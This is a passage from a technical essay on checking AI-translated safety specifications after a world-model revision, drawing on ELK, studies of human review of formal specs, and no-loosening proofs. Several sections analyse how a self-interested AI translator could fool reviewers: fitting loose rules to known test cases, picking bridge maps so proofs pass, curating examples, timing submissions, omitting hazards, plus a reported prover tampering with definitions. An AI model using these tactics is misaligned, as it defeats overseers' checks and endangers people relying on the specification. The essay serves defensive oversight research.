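Researchers have used libraries of this kind to measure how well language models write specifications. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues introduced an early method, nl2postcond, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). They had three models write postconditions, conditions that a program's output must satisfy, for 164 Python problems. They counted a postcondition as correct if it accepted a reference program's outputs on all the tests, an average of 775 per problem. The condition "true" would always pass this check, so they also measured the share of faulty programs that each correct postcondition rejected.

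When the researchers asked GPT-4 for postconditions that captured everything a function should do, 63 per cent were correct, and the correct ones rejected an average of 85 per cent of the faulty programs. When they asked for simple postconditions that captured only one aspect of the function, 77 per cent were correct, but these rejected only 52 per cent of the faulty programs. Testing against a library of only acceptable cases would therefore have favoured the weaker specifications.

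The source of the faulty programs also mattered. Some were GPT-3.5's failed attempts to solve the problem, while others contained errors that the researchers had told it to include. GPT-4's simple postconditions rejected only 40 per cent of the programs with unintended errors. A library of planted errors can therefore make a specification look stronger than it is.

*Verus-SpecGym* tests newer models on harder problems. Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked AI agents to write specifications in Verus. They extended Verus to run specifications on concrete inputs and outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. The agents saw three sample cases per problem, all of which the specification should accept. The other cases were hidden, and a specification had to get every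 one right.

| Model | Right on all cases it should accept | Right on all cases | Share of apparent successes that fail when the other cases are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |

Some of the failures in the last column are loose specifications that accepted wrong outputs. These are dangerous because a faulty program could pass verification against them. Others accepted invalid inputs, which only obliges a program to handle more situations than necessary.

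Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, or about 26 per cent. The tests were more reliable for these errors, but the comparison included only errors that the tests had caught, so the judge could not have done better. The researchers acknowledge that a finite set of tests can't rule out every error.

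### Cases that people cannot label

A scenario library depends on accurate labels, and a revised world model may contain states that people can't judge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explore this problem by imagining an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

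At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answer in every case that people can label correctly, but differ when an honest answer matters most, such as when a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake that nobody could detect on camera.

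Labelling errors make things worse because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better. In the tank example, if the only gauge is in the first compartment and engineers label every case from its reading, they will label (5, 15) acceptable. C will then match every label in the library, while A, the right translation, will appear to contain errors.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better data. A trusted person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the case, which would defeat a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick the person might have thought of. AI assistants could help people understand more cases, but a reporter could simulate people with assistants, and it would still fail wherever the predictor relies on something none of them understand. In the worst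 case, the best predictive model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people can't use it to label anything except the video.

They concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case, and looked for ways to penalise human simulators for features such as complexity or computing time. They found possible counterexamples to these methods too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a public contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The organisers gave counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, including those that won prizes. These counterexamples are situations in which a method could fail, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

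Translating a specification is easier in one respect, because the result is a formula that people can read and a solver can analyse. If p1 and p2 really are the pressures, a formula about them can't refer to what an engineer would conclude. But it could if the specification used a variable such as `wall_is_safe`, whose value comes from a neural network trained on engineers' labels.

### Deviant interpretations

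Even perfect labels do not determine what a term refers to. In logic, an interpretation gives each term in a set of sentences something to refer to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under at least one interpretation. There are usually many, including *deviant interpretations*, in which the terms refer to things nobody had in mind. Adding sentences excludes some of these, unless the new sentences follow logically from the old ones.

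A bridge map interprets the old model's terms. An unrestricted bridge map can turn the old tank rule into any rule on the new states, including any rule that fits the library. If people label 100 of the tank's 441 states, 2³⁴¹ specifications still match every label.

Limiting the map's complexity would exclude most of these, but not B or C. To exclude B and C, people need either labels for cases with unequal pressures or other evidence, such as a diagram showing which part of the tank each gauge measures.

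### Whether a translator can extend the library

People can label only some of the cases, so it would help if an AI system could label the rest. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a system able to do this safely, even to a small extent, would have implausible powers.

The argument concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an "easy set" of cases that people can answer perfectly. The system has to use these answers to produce a reporter that is both *conservative* and *helpful*. A conservative reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. A helpful reporter correctly answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

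Because a conservative reporter is never wrong when it answers yes, people can add its new yes cases to the easy set and run the system again. Each helpful reporter adds at least one more case. If the system can always find another helpful reporter while unanswered cases remain, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly, so a finite set of easy answers would produce an oracle. In the tank example, the 11 acceptable states with equal pressures would lead to all 121 acceptable states, without anyone labelling a state with unequal pressures.

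The authors find this hard to believe because extending a concept to unfamiliar situations depends on what people value. Their example is an operation that turns a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. Someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules could not have supplied labels that reveal this difference. A system that stopped before reaching such cases would need to know when to stop, and the authors think this also requires knowing what people value. They acknowledge that they have not proved such a system impossible.

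Several readers objected in the comments:

- **Endless trivial progress.** Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short essays. Each new reporter might simply learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would always answer new cases but never learn anything about astrology. The authors agreed, and suggested requiring each reporter to answer a fixed share of the remaining cases.
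- **Different truths behind the same labels.** If two situations have identical easy cases but different right answers to a harder one, a conservative reporter must answer no to the harder one. The authors replied that this reasoning would seem to make all learning from examples impossible, yet people do learn concepts from a few examples.
- **No new evidence.** A system that has already drawn every justified conclusion from its data can't learn more by labelling further cases itself. The authors accepted this, but said that the repeated steps might just be a slow way of drawing those conclusions. They thought the open question was how much information the easy cases contain.
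- **Refusing to answer.** A reporter could label difficult cases "ambiguous", and a planner could choose actions with clearly safe results. The authors thought that recognising an ambiguous case was the same problem of knowing when to stop.

The objection about identical labels seems strongest for safety specifications. One plant might have a limit of 10 bar because the wall could burst, and another because a permit restricts the total amount of gas. Both would label every case with equal pressures the same way, but pressures of 5 and 15 bar are dangerous only in the first plant. The paper's comparison with ordinary learning does not remove this difficulty, because ordinary learning tolerates occasional errors, while a conservative reporter must never err in one direction.

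Relaxing the requirement to 99 per cent certainty does not clearly help. The authors suggested combining several reporters trained on different sensors and accepting only cases on which they all answer yes. A commenter replied with an example in which every reporter makes the same small error, so requiring agreement never removes the error. The same could happen with several AI translators all trained on cases with equal pressures. Labels that a translator adds to its own library are therefore not independent evidence. New evidence has to come from another source, such as engineers who test a divided tank until it bursts.

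### Which libraries a self-interested translator can beat

A translator that knows every case in a fixed library can write a loose rule that fits all of them. Suppose the library contains the 21 inherited cases plus (5, 15) and (15, 5), both labelled unacceptable. A translator could add a clause to B requiring the two pressures to differ by less than 10 bar. The clause looks like an extra precaution, and the new rule matches all 23 labels, but the rule still accepts 40 dangerous states, such as (6, 14).

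Hiding the library prevents this only if the translator can't guess what is in it. Keeping an inherited library secret doesn't help, because anyone who has seen the old model knows that all the cases have equal pressures.

Fresh, hidden cases are much harder to beat, but less so when a translator can try repeatedly. If examiners draw ten new random cases for each submission, a translator that submits B ten times has a 44 per cent chance of passing at least once. If the examiners also keep every old case, B can't pass once it has failed. But telling the translator which case it failed lets it repair only that case, and withholding the case makes it harder for an honest translator to correct a mistake. Random cases also leave narrow loopholes open, so a translator that understands the odds would loosen one rare state instead of writing B.

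A solver search relies much less on secrecy. Even a translator that knows exactly how the search works cannot hide a difference, provided that the rival specification is strict where the translator's is loose and the solver finishes. Examiners should therefore treat a timeout as a failure, or the translator could benefit from writing formulas that are hard to analyse. They also need cases from outside the model. If the translator's revised model has no variable for the pressure in the second compartment, no search within that model can find a dangerous state there. An accident report of 5 bar on one side of a partition and 15 bar on the other would reveal the omission.

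## Human re-approval

People who run a plant often know things that its world model leaves out, such as where a partition is and what happened the last time one side of it overfilled. In re-approval, a person uses that knowledge to check the translated specification before signing it off. The value of this check depends on what the reviewer has to judge and who prepares the material.

### What a reviewer has to judge

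Suppose the translator proposes candidate B, which limits the average of the two pressures to 10 bar. The reviewer first has to understand the new variables, p1 and p2, and decide whether they capture everything relevant about the tank. The reviewer then has to examine the bridge map, which matches each pair of pressures with a tank in the old model at their average pressure. After that, the reviewer must decide whether the rewritten specification still serves the requirement to keep the wall from bursting. It also helps to look at the states whose classification has changed, because those changes are the practical consequences of the translation.

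A list of changed states can mislead because it depends on the bridge map used to look up the old classification. Under the averaging map, the list for B is empty, because B is that map's default translation. Under a map that takes the larger pressure, 110 states change from unacceptable to acceptable. A reviewer who reads "no changes" therefore learns nothing about B until someone has justified the map.

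Re-approval is harder than the original approval in one respect. The people who approved the original rule knew what "the pressure in the tank" meant, but p1 and p2 come from a model that an AI system wrote, and they may never have heard of the partition. Yet the decision can look more routine, because the requirement is the same, somebody has already accepted the rule, and the translation can seem clerical. A loose specification causes no loss until something bursts, whereas every day of review costs money if the plant is running on its backup controller in the meantime.

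### How well people read formal specifications

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell a good formal specification from a bad one. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how quantities change over time, such as "the speed stays below 5 between seconds 10 and 20". Of the 62 adult participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems.

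Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification that constrained the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and bring a flag home. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and loses, which means the specification is too loose.

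Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent. Many preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they also made the dangerous error of approving specifications that allowed blue to lose more often than not. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, and also connect the result with status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are.

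Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). Participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, while the others were slightly more confident when they were right. The familiar group had only 13 people, so the measurement is imprecise, but it is a reason not to treat an expert's certainty as evidence that a specification is sound.

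Siu and colleagues did not extend their figures to real reviews, where people would have more practice and more at stake. Real specifications would also be harder to read than those in the experiment, which had 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues reanalysed another team's data on students and researchers who already knew a related logic. These people were more accurate overall, but they too had more trouble recognising behaviour that broke a rule than behaviour that met it. Siu and colleagues also found that none of 25 papers describing temporal-logic specifications as understandable to people had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

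*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tried to improve reviewers' performance by making them work through examples. It recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. Two groups had to draw paths for the player before they answered. To answer "valid", they needed three paths that met the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", they needed one that met it and lost. One of these groups got automatic feedback on whether its paths met the specification. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

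The group with feedback got 67 per cent right, the group without it 66 per cent and the control group 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These differences were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" did not reappear. Participants in both experiments saw each specification for the first time, so neither experiment measures how much an earlier approval makes people more likely to approve again.

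### Judging cases instead of formulas

A reviewer who has to approve B sees the formula (p1 + p2) / 2 ≤ 10. To find the fault, the reviewer must think of a state that satisfies the formula but is still dangerous. It is much easier to judge whether a given state is acceptable, such as 14 bar in one compartment and 4 in the other. An engineer who knows that the wall withstands up to 10 bar will reject that state. B accepts it because the average is 9 bar, so the engineer's answer shows that B is wrong. Candidate C limits only the first compartment, so it rejects 14 bar in the first and 4 in the second but accepts the reverse. The reviewer therefore needs to see both states.

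Prasad, Austen and colleagues compared these two ways of reviewing in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026). Their tool, PICK, takes several candidate formalisations of an English description and finds concrete cases on which the candidates differ. The user accepts or rejects each case, and PICK drops a candidate after two answers that conflict with it. In the experiments, some participants judged cases, while others read the candidates and either chose one or answered that none was right. Each group had 50 people with programming experience.

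The first four tasks in the table concern regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others. The last three concern access-control policies, which determine who may do what with a file or a computer. Each figure is the share of participants who reached the right result.

| Task | Read the candidates | Judged cases, candidates visible | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
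|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging cases gave better results on every task, though the differences for variable names and for firewalls and servers could be due to chance. The task with calendar dates is the closest to reviewing a faulty translation, because the right answer was to reject every pattern. Only 13 of the 50 readers did so, while 32 approved a wrong pattern. The most popular wrong pattern, chosen by 19 readers, had swapped the long and short months, so it accepted 31 April and rejected 31 January. Nobody chose the crudest pattern, which accepted any digits in the right places. Of the 13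 readers who regularly used regular expressions, none got both the dates and the strings of a's and b's right.

The 66 and 70 per cent for dates may somewhat overstate people's accuracy. A person who misjudges a few cases can also reject every candidate, which happened to be the right answer for the dates. In the access-control tasks, which all had a right candidate, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely as readers to reject everything. For a safety specification, wrongly rejecting every candidate is better than accepting a loose rule, because the translator then has to try again.

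Prasad and colleagues also gave 50 people with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic three tasks from earlier studies of trained users. They reached the right formula 56 per cent of the time by judging example sequences. The trained users, who had to write the formulas themselves, were right 43 to 44 per cent of the time. The two jobs differ, but the result suggests that a plant engineer does not need to read logic to help check a specification.

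### Aids for reviewers

In 2023, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues introduced nl2spec, a tool that shows how a language model interpreted each part of an English requirement. One example sentence forbids two grants from being active together until permission is given. The tool produces a formula for the whole sentence and partial translations that each pair a phrase with a piece of logic. The user can edit, delete or add pairs, which the model then uses to correct the formula. In the tank example, the tool would pair "the pressure in the tank" with (p1 + p2) / 2, the step a reviewer should question. Cosler and colleagues ran a user study to collect difficult examples for measuring translation quality, so the study does not show how often people notice a wrong pair.

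Two of nl2spec's developers later worked on ARTEMIS, which asks users to judge example cases. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) argue that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing it, even when it is broken into pieces. ARTEMIS first has a language model rewrite the requirement in a restricted form of English with a fixed logical meaning. For example, one autopilot requirement covers what happens on "exceeding sensor limits". The restricted form distinguishes "upon limit", which applies the first time the limit is exceeded, from "whenever limit", which applies every time. ARTEMIS then generates short sequences of events on which the candidate translations differ, and the user accepts or rejects each sequence.

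To keep the user's work manageable, ARTEMIS tests one part of the requirement at a time, so each sequence involves only 3.3 variables on average. It also looks for sequences that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates whichever answer the user gives. None of the 218 requirements tested, from fields such as aviation and medical ventilators, needed more than 11 sequences, whereas an earlier method needed up to 93.

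However, a simulated user answered these questions, always in line with an expert's formula. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a method that halves the candidates has little redundancy. If a reviewer judges each sequence correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance of getting 11 in a row right is about 31 per cent. PICK's rule of two conflicting answers partly addresses this but requires more questions. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, consider labelled examples so error-prone that they propose multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour instead.

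Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that there was always a right answer to find. On its own, the language model failed to produce a plausible candidate for 31 of the 218 requirements within 1,000 attempts. For those requirements, a reviewer would need to reject every candidate, as in the task with calendar dates.

Reviewers could also write the rule themselves and have a program compare their version with the translator's. This requires a tool that people can use without training in logic. *VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) describes one in which users assemble a rule from diagrams of how a signal should behave, and the tool converts it into temporal logic. The paper reported that people with no experience with requirements could write rules accurately this way. The study tested only how well people write rules, but even an imperfect rule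 written independently would give a reviewer something to compare with B besides the translator's account of it.

ARIA wants its Safeguarded AI programme to produce auditing tools that show people the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions behind a specification. It also wants tools that direct reviewers to where they are most needed and let them trace who or what made a particular choice. In the tank example, reviewers could trace the choice of the averaging map to the translator. HASH, a software company, leads this part of the programme and is studying how people and AI agents can write and audit specifications together. These tools are still only planned, but the experiments with PICK suggest that tools for finding edge cases are worth building.

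### A favourable case from mathematics

Human approval worked well for the most famous AI-assisted proof so far, that of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known series of exceptions, have a real part of one half. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, most of which nobody needed to read.

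The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four points that outsiders had to confirm. For the proof, they had to confirm that the code compiles and that several independent checkers accept every step. For the statement, experts in Lean and number theory had to confirm that the formal version is the Riemann hypothesis, and someone had to show that Alpöge's code proves that version. To show this, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the same as the statement in that file.

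The definitions behind the statement also needed protection, because changing the definition of the zeta function would have changed the theorem's meaning but not its text. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files used in the check were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. This rules out the kind of tampering LongCat-Flash-Prover learned in training, when it left theorems intact but edited the material around them.

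Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described Mathlib's statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof. Their project also used the surrounding definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers in arithmetic progressions, which mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have hindered that proof.

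The release also included new statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes actual zeros whose real part is exactly 0. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would have made the statement false, and the mistake would have come to light because a false statement has no valid proof. A condition that excluded too many zeros would have been more dangerous, because it would have made the theorem easier to prove. So even in mathematics, people needed to read a few new lines carefully.

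A revised world model consists largely of such new lines. Its variables may be a day old, and the translator may be the only one that has ever used them. Number theorists had fixed what the Riemann hypothesis meant before anyone could prove it, whereas a translator may already know which version of a specification the system can satisfy when it proposes one. A proof checker also cannot confirm that p1 is the pressure in the first compartment, which is a physical question that does not arise in mathematics.

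Engineers can partly make up for a new model's lack of a track record by checking whether it reproduces past pressure tests and accidents, much as Loeffler and Stoll's definitions reproduced a known theorem. For the tank, those tests must include cases with unequal pressures.

### When the translator prepares the review

A translator that gains from B can get it approved without lying. If the compartments are alike, it can truthfully describe the average as the pressure the tank would reach with the partition open, which makes the bridge map sound natural. This omits only that each wall bears the pressure next to it. Familiar words make such an omission easier to miss. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Rick Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in a formal language reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to real-world things, because they fell back on what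 they knew about those things.

Control over the examples is even more useful to the translator. B classifies 331 of the tank's 441 states correctly, and the translator could show a reviewer all 331 without revealing an error. If the translator also supplies the candidates for a tool like PICK, it can leave out A and make the others differ only in ways that don't matter.

The translator can also choose errors that reviewers are likely to miss. In the calendar-date task, the pattern with swapped months fooled 19 readers and the crudest pattern fooled none, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to whether reviewers would catch an error chosen by a well-informed translator. A second reviewer helps less than one might hope, because people tend to fall for the same mistakes.

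The pace of revision matters because careful review is slow. The control group in Hurley and colleagues' experiment spent about two minutes on each specification and got 62 per cent right. At that speed, reviewing 200 revised clauses would take one person nearly seven hours, and ARIA expects AI agents to work orders of magnitude faster than people are used to. A translator that decides when to revise the model could submit a loose clause when reviewers are busy, or spread one loosening over several small revisions. People can limit this by setting the timetable themselves and keeping the old specification in force until the review is complete. PICK would also help because it saves a user's earlier judgements and applies them automatically to each new set of candidates. A reviewer who had rejected 14 bar next to 4 would not have to remember that judgement at the next revision.

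Letting reviewers choose their own cases takes control of the examples away from the translator, but it helps only if reviewers look for ways the specification could fail. Hurley and colleagues' participants built their own cases and did not do significantly better. An invalid specification can still allow three winning paths, and people who misjudged invalid specifications had often drawn paths that met the rules. One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it might fail to reach the goal in time.

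For the tank, the same approach means looking only at states the specification accepts and asking which could burst a wall. Nearly half of the states B accepts are dangerous, so a random sample of ten would include at least one dangerous state about 99.8 per cent of the time. A reviewer can also have a solver find the accepted state with the highest pressure in any compartment. That pressure is 10 bar under A and 20 bar under B, where the other compartment is empty. An explanation of averages is unlikely to convince the reviewer that the 20 bar state is safe.

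This gives the reviewer a question that does not depend on the translator's reading of the old rule, but a reviewer who has never heard of the partition will not think to ask about each compartment separately. Somebody other than the translator should therefore introduce reviewers to the new variables before they see the proposed specification, and reviewers should write down the harms they want to rule out before they read the translator's explanation.

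## Conservativity and no-loosening proofs

Tests on random cases can miss a rule that is too loose in one state out of 10,000, and a busy reviewer can overlook the problem. A proof covers every state, and a small trusted program can check it no matter who wrote it. People could require a translator to prove that each translation has certain properties. Choosing these properties is the hard part. Logicians have long used one called conservativity to test whether an addition to a theory is harmless, but proving it helps very little in judging whether a specification is too loose.

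### Conservative extensions

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. An extension adds new symbols and axioms. It is a *conservative extension* if it proves no new statement in the old vocabulary.

Suppose that in the old theory of the tank, the only axiom about the pressure p is that it lies between 0 and 20 bar. An engineer adds the symbol "alarm" and the axiom "if p is above 10, the alarm sounds". This extension is conservative because it implies nothing new about p. Suppose a translator then adds the symbol "relief valve", with one axiom that the valve is open whenever p is above 10 and another that p is never above 10 while the valve is open. Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they imply that p never exceeds 10 bar. An AI system could then prove itself safe however hard it ran the pumps. A conservativity check would reject these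 axioms because this limit on p does not follow from the old theory.

A second definition of conservativity uses what logicians call models, which are assignments of meanings that make a theory's axioms true. We call them "structures" here to avoid confusion with world models. An extension is conservative in this sense if every structure for the old theory can be made into a structure for the new one by giving the new symbols suitable meanings. The alarm passes this test because it can sound whenever its axiom requires. The relief valve fails because at 15 bar it can be neither open nor closed without breaking one of the axioms.

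Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments*, explain that the model-based property implies the proof-based one, but that the converse fails except in very expressive logics. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, give an example that is easy to adapt to a plant. In the old theory, every pump has a valve. In the extension, every pump has an electric valve and a valve that is not electric, so every pump must have at least two. A plant with one valve per pump satisfies the old theory but cannot satisfy the extension, whichever valves are electric, so the extension fails the model-based test. In a language that cannot count, however, no sentence in the old vocabulary can express "at least two valves", so the extension passes the proof-based test. A conservativity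 proof in a weak language can therefore miss a change that a richer language could express.

The simplest kind of extension is a *definitional extension*, which adds a new name with an exact definition, such as "overfull means that p is above 10".

### Why any definition of "safe" passes

Every definitional extension is conservative if the name it defines is new. Botoeva and colleagues give a short proof for description logics, which are languages for defining technical vocabularies, and the same argument works in first-order logic. If the old theory does not prove a statement in the old vocabulary, some structure satisfies the theory but makes the statement false. Giving the new name the meaning its definition prescribes makes that structure satisfy the definition too. The statement is still false because it does not contain the new name, so the extended theory does not prove it either.

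This argument works whatever the definition says. In the model of the divided tank, a translator could define "safe" in any of these ways:

- the larger of p1 and p2 is at most 10 (candidate A)
- the average of p1 and p2 is at most 10 (candidate B)
- p1 is at most 10 (candidate C)
- p2 is an odd number
- every state is safe

All five definitions are conservative. A translator could attach a valid conservativity proof to the last one, which counts all 441 states as safe. The proof would show that the definition adds no hidden claims about the pressures, but not that "safe" means anything like what people intended.

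Requiring the name to be new has some value. When a revision changes `p` from absolute to gauge pressure, a translator that may only add definitions cannot reuse `p`. It has to introduce a name such as `p_gauge` and define it as `p` minus 1, so the old rule keeps its meaning.

A conservative extension keeps every old axiom, but many revisions contradict some of them and so are not extensions. For example, the old tank model assumes a single pressure, and the discovery of the partition shows this is false. Botoeva and colleagues point out that comparing versions of an ontology often requires a broader notion, *inseparability*. Two theories are inseparable for a chosen vocabulary if they prove the same statements in that vocabulary. People could use inseparability to confirm that a revision of the tank model has not changed anything about, say, the cooling system, but this would not test a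 definition of "safe" in the new variables.

### Obligations that constrain the new specification

To constrain what "safe" means, a proof has to compare the new specification with the old one. The *no-loosening obligation* requires a proof that every state the new specification accepts corresponds, under the bridge map b, to a state the old one accepted:

if P′(s′) is true, then P(b(s′)) is true, for every new state s′

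The obligation allows the new specification to be stricter than the old one. It holds trivially even if the new specification rejects everything, because there are then no accepted states to check.

A *non-vacuity obligation* requires the translator to exhibit one state that the new specification accepts and one that it rejects. This rules out only specifications that accept everything or nothing. Candidate C does neither, so it passes, and a training penalty for trivial specifications would not apply to it either.

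The no-loosening obligation is much more demanding. The table shows, for each candidate, the number of accepted states whose counterparts violate the old rule, "p is at most 10 bar". A candidate passes only if this number is zero.

| Bridge map | A: larger pressure ≤ 10 | B: average ≤ 10 | C: p1 ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p1 and p2 | 0 | 0 | 55, such as (9, 13) |
| Larger of p1 and p2 | 0 | 110, such as (14, 4) | 110, such as (9, 13) |
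| p1 | 0 | 55, such as (14, 4) | 0 |

With the averaging map, A and B pass and C fails. C accepts a state with 9 bar in the first compartment and 13 bar in the second, but the map gives their average, 11 bar, which the old rule rejects. With the map that takes the larger pressure, B fails too. It accepts 14 and 4 bar because their average is 9, but the map gives 14 bar, which the old rule rejects. When the map is p1, C passes and B fails.

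B and C can therefore each get a valid proof if the translator also chooses the map. A map that sends every new state to 5 bar would let any specification pass. Like the default translation, the proof depends on the map being right.

A passes under all three maps. To depend less on any one map, people could require a proof for every map they can't rule out, or let the map return a set of old states and require all of them to be acceptable. For example, (9, 13) could correspond to every pressure from 9 to 13 bar, and A would then be the loosest specification that passes. But if the set is broad, this requirement may forbid new states that are safe.

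Comparing single states does not work for every specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for hyperproperties, which compare several possible runs of a system. One example is a rule that a plant's public readings must not depend on a secret recipe. No single state can break that rule, so a no-loosening proof for it would have to compare sets of runs.

### Sound abstraction

A further obligation tests whether the bridge map fits the way the two models change over time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues define a *sound abstraction* of a detailed model as a coarser model that allows for everything the detailed one can do. For a translation, the detailed model is usually the new one. Let f′ be its dynamics, f the dynamics of the old model, and b a bridge map that may return several old states. The condition is

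f′ ∘ b ⪯ b ∘ f

where the operation on the left of each ∘ comes first. Start with any new state. Running the new model for one step and then translating the result must give an outcome that is also possible if one translates first and then runs the old model. The old model may predict too many outcomes but never too few.

If the condition holds, a proof that a controller keeps the old model out of forbidden states carries over to the new model. Any route to a forbidden state in the new model would have a counterpart in the old one, and the proof rules out that counterpart.

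The tank example shows that whether a map satisfies the condition depends heavily on what the models describe. In the undivided tank, one minute of pumping raises p by 1 bar. If each compartment has half the volume, pumping into one of them for a minute raises its pressure by 2 bar and the average by 1 bar. The averaging map therefore satisfies the condition for pumping. The map that takes the larger pressure does not, because pumping can take the tank from (10, 10) to (12, 10), while the old model predicts 11 bar. A check limited to pumping would therefore favour the map that lets B pass.

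If both models also describe the wall, the averaging map no longer works, because it matches a tank at 5 and 15 bar, which may burst, with one at 10 bar, which holds. The map that takes the larger pressure describes the wall correctly but still fails on pumping. To satisfy the condition, engineers would have to widen the old model so that a minute of pumping can raise the pressure by anything from 0 to 2 bar, and then redo any proofs that relied on the narrower prediction.

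Such failures are normal, since people often revise a model because it was wrong. But whoever repairs the old model can influence the outcome. A translator could "repair" it by allowing the wall to burst at any pressure, and the averaging map would then pass.

Conservativity offers a similar test of a bridge map that does not involve dynamics. Botoeva and colleagues explain that people who link two ontologies with mapping statements usually don't want the mapping to change the meaning of either ontology's own terms. The test therefore combines the old theory, the new theory and the mapping, and checks whether the combination proves anything in one theory's vocabulary that the theory doesn't prove alone. Suppose both tank theories specify exactly when the wall may burst, and the mapping sets p equal to the average of p1 and p2. If the two pressures are 5 and 15 bar, the new theory implies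 that the wall may burst, but the old theory implies that it can't, because the average is only 10 bar. The combined theory therefore proves that these two pressures never occur together. The new theory doesn't prove this alone, so the test rejects the averaging map. This works only if the two theories share the term "may burst". If they use different terms for bursting and the translator supplies the link between them, it can choose a link that hides the conflict.

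### Hazards that the old specification never covered

A revision may also reveal a danger that nobody knew about when the old rule was written. Suppose the new tank model shows that the partition breaks when the pressures on its two sides differ by more than 6 bar, and that the broken pieces can damage the wall. Of the 121 states that Candidate A accepts, 20 would break the partition, including one with 2 bar on one side and 10 on the other.

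A passes the no-loosening obligation under all three maps because the old rule limited only the pressure in the tank. A is also non-vacuous, and a sound abstraction would not require the old rule to mention the partition. Every proof could therefore be correct, and the specification would still not keep the tank from bursting, which is what people wanted it to do.

No-loosening proofs thus preserve the old specification, including its omissions. To cover the partition, someone has to go back to the natural-language requirement and ask what else in the new model could violate it. A self-interested translator has no reason to point out such omissions, and it could stay silent about them without falsifying anything.

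### Protecting the core of a specification

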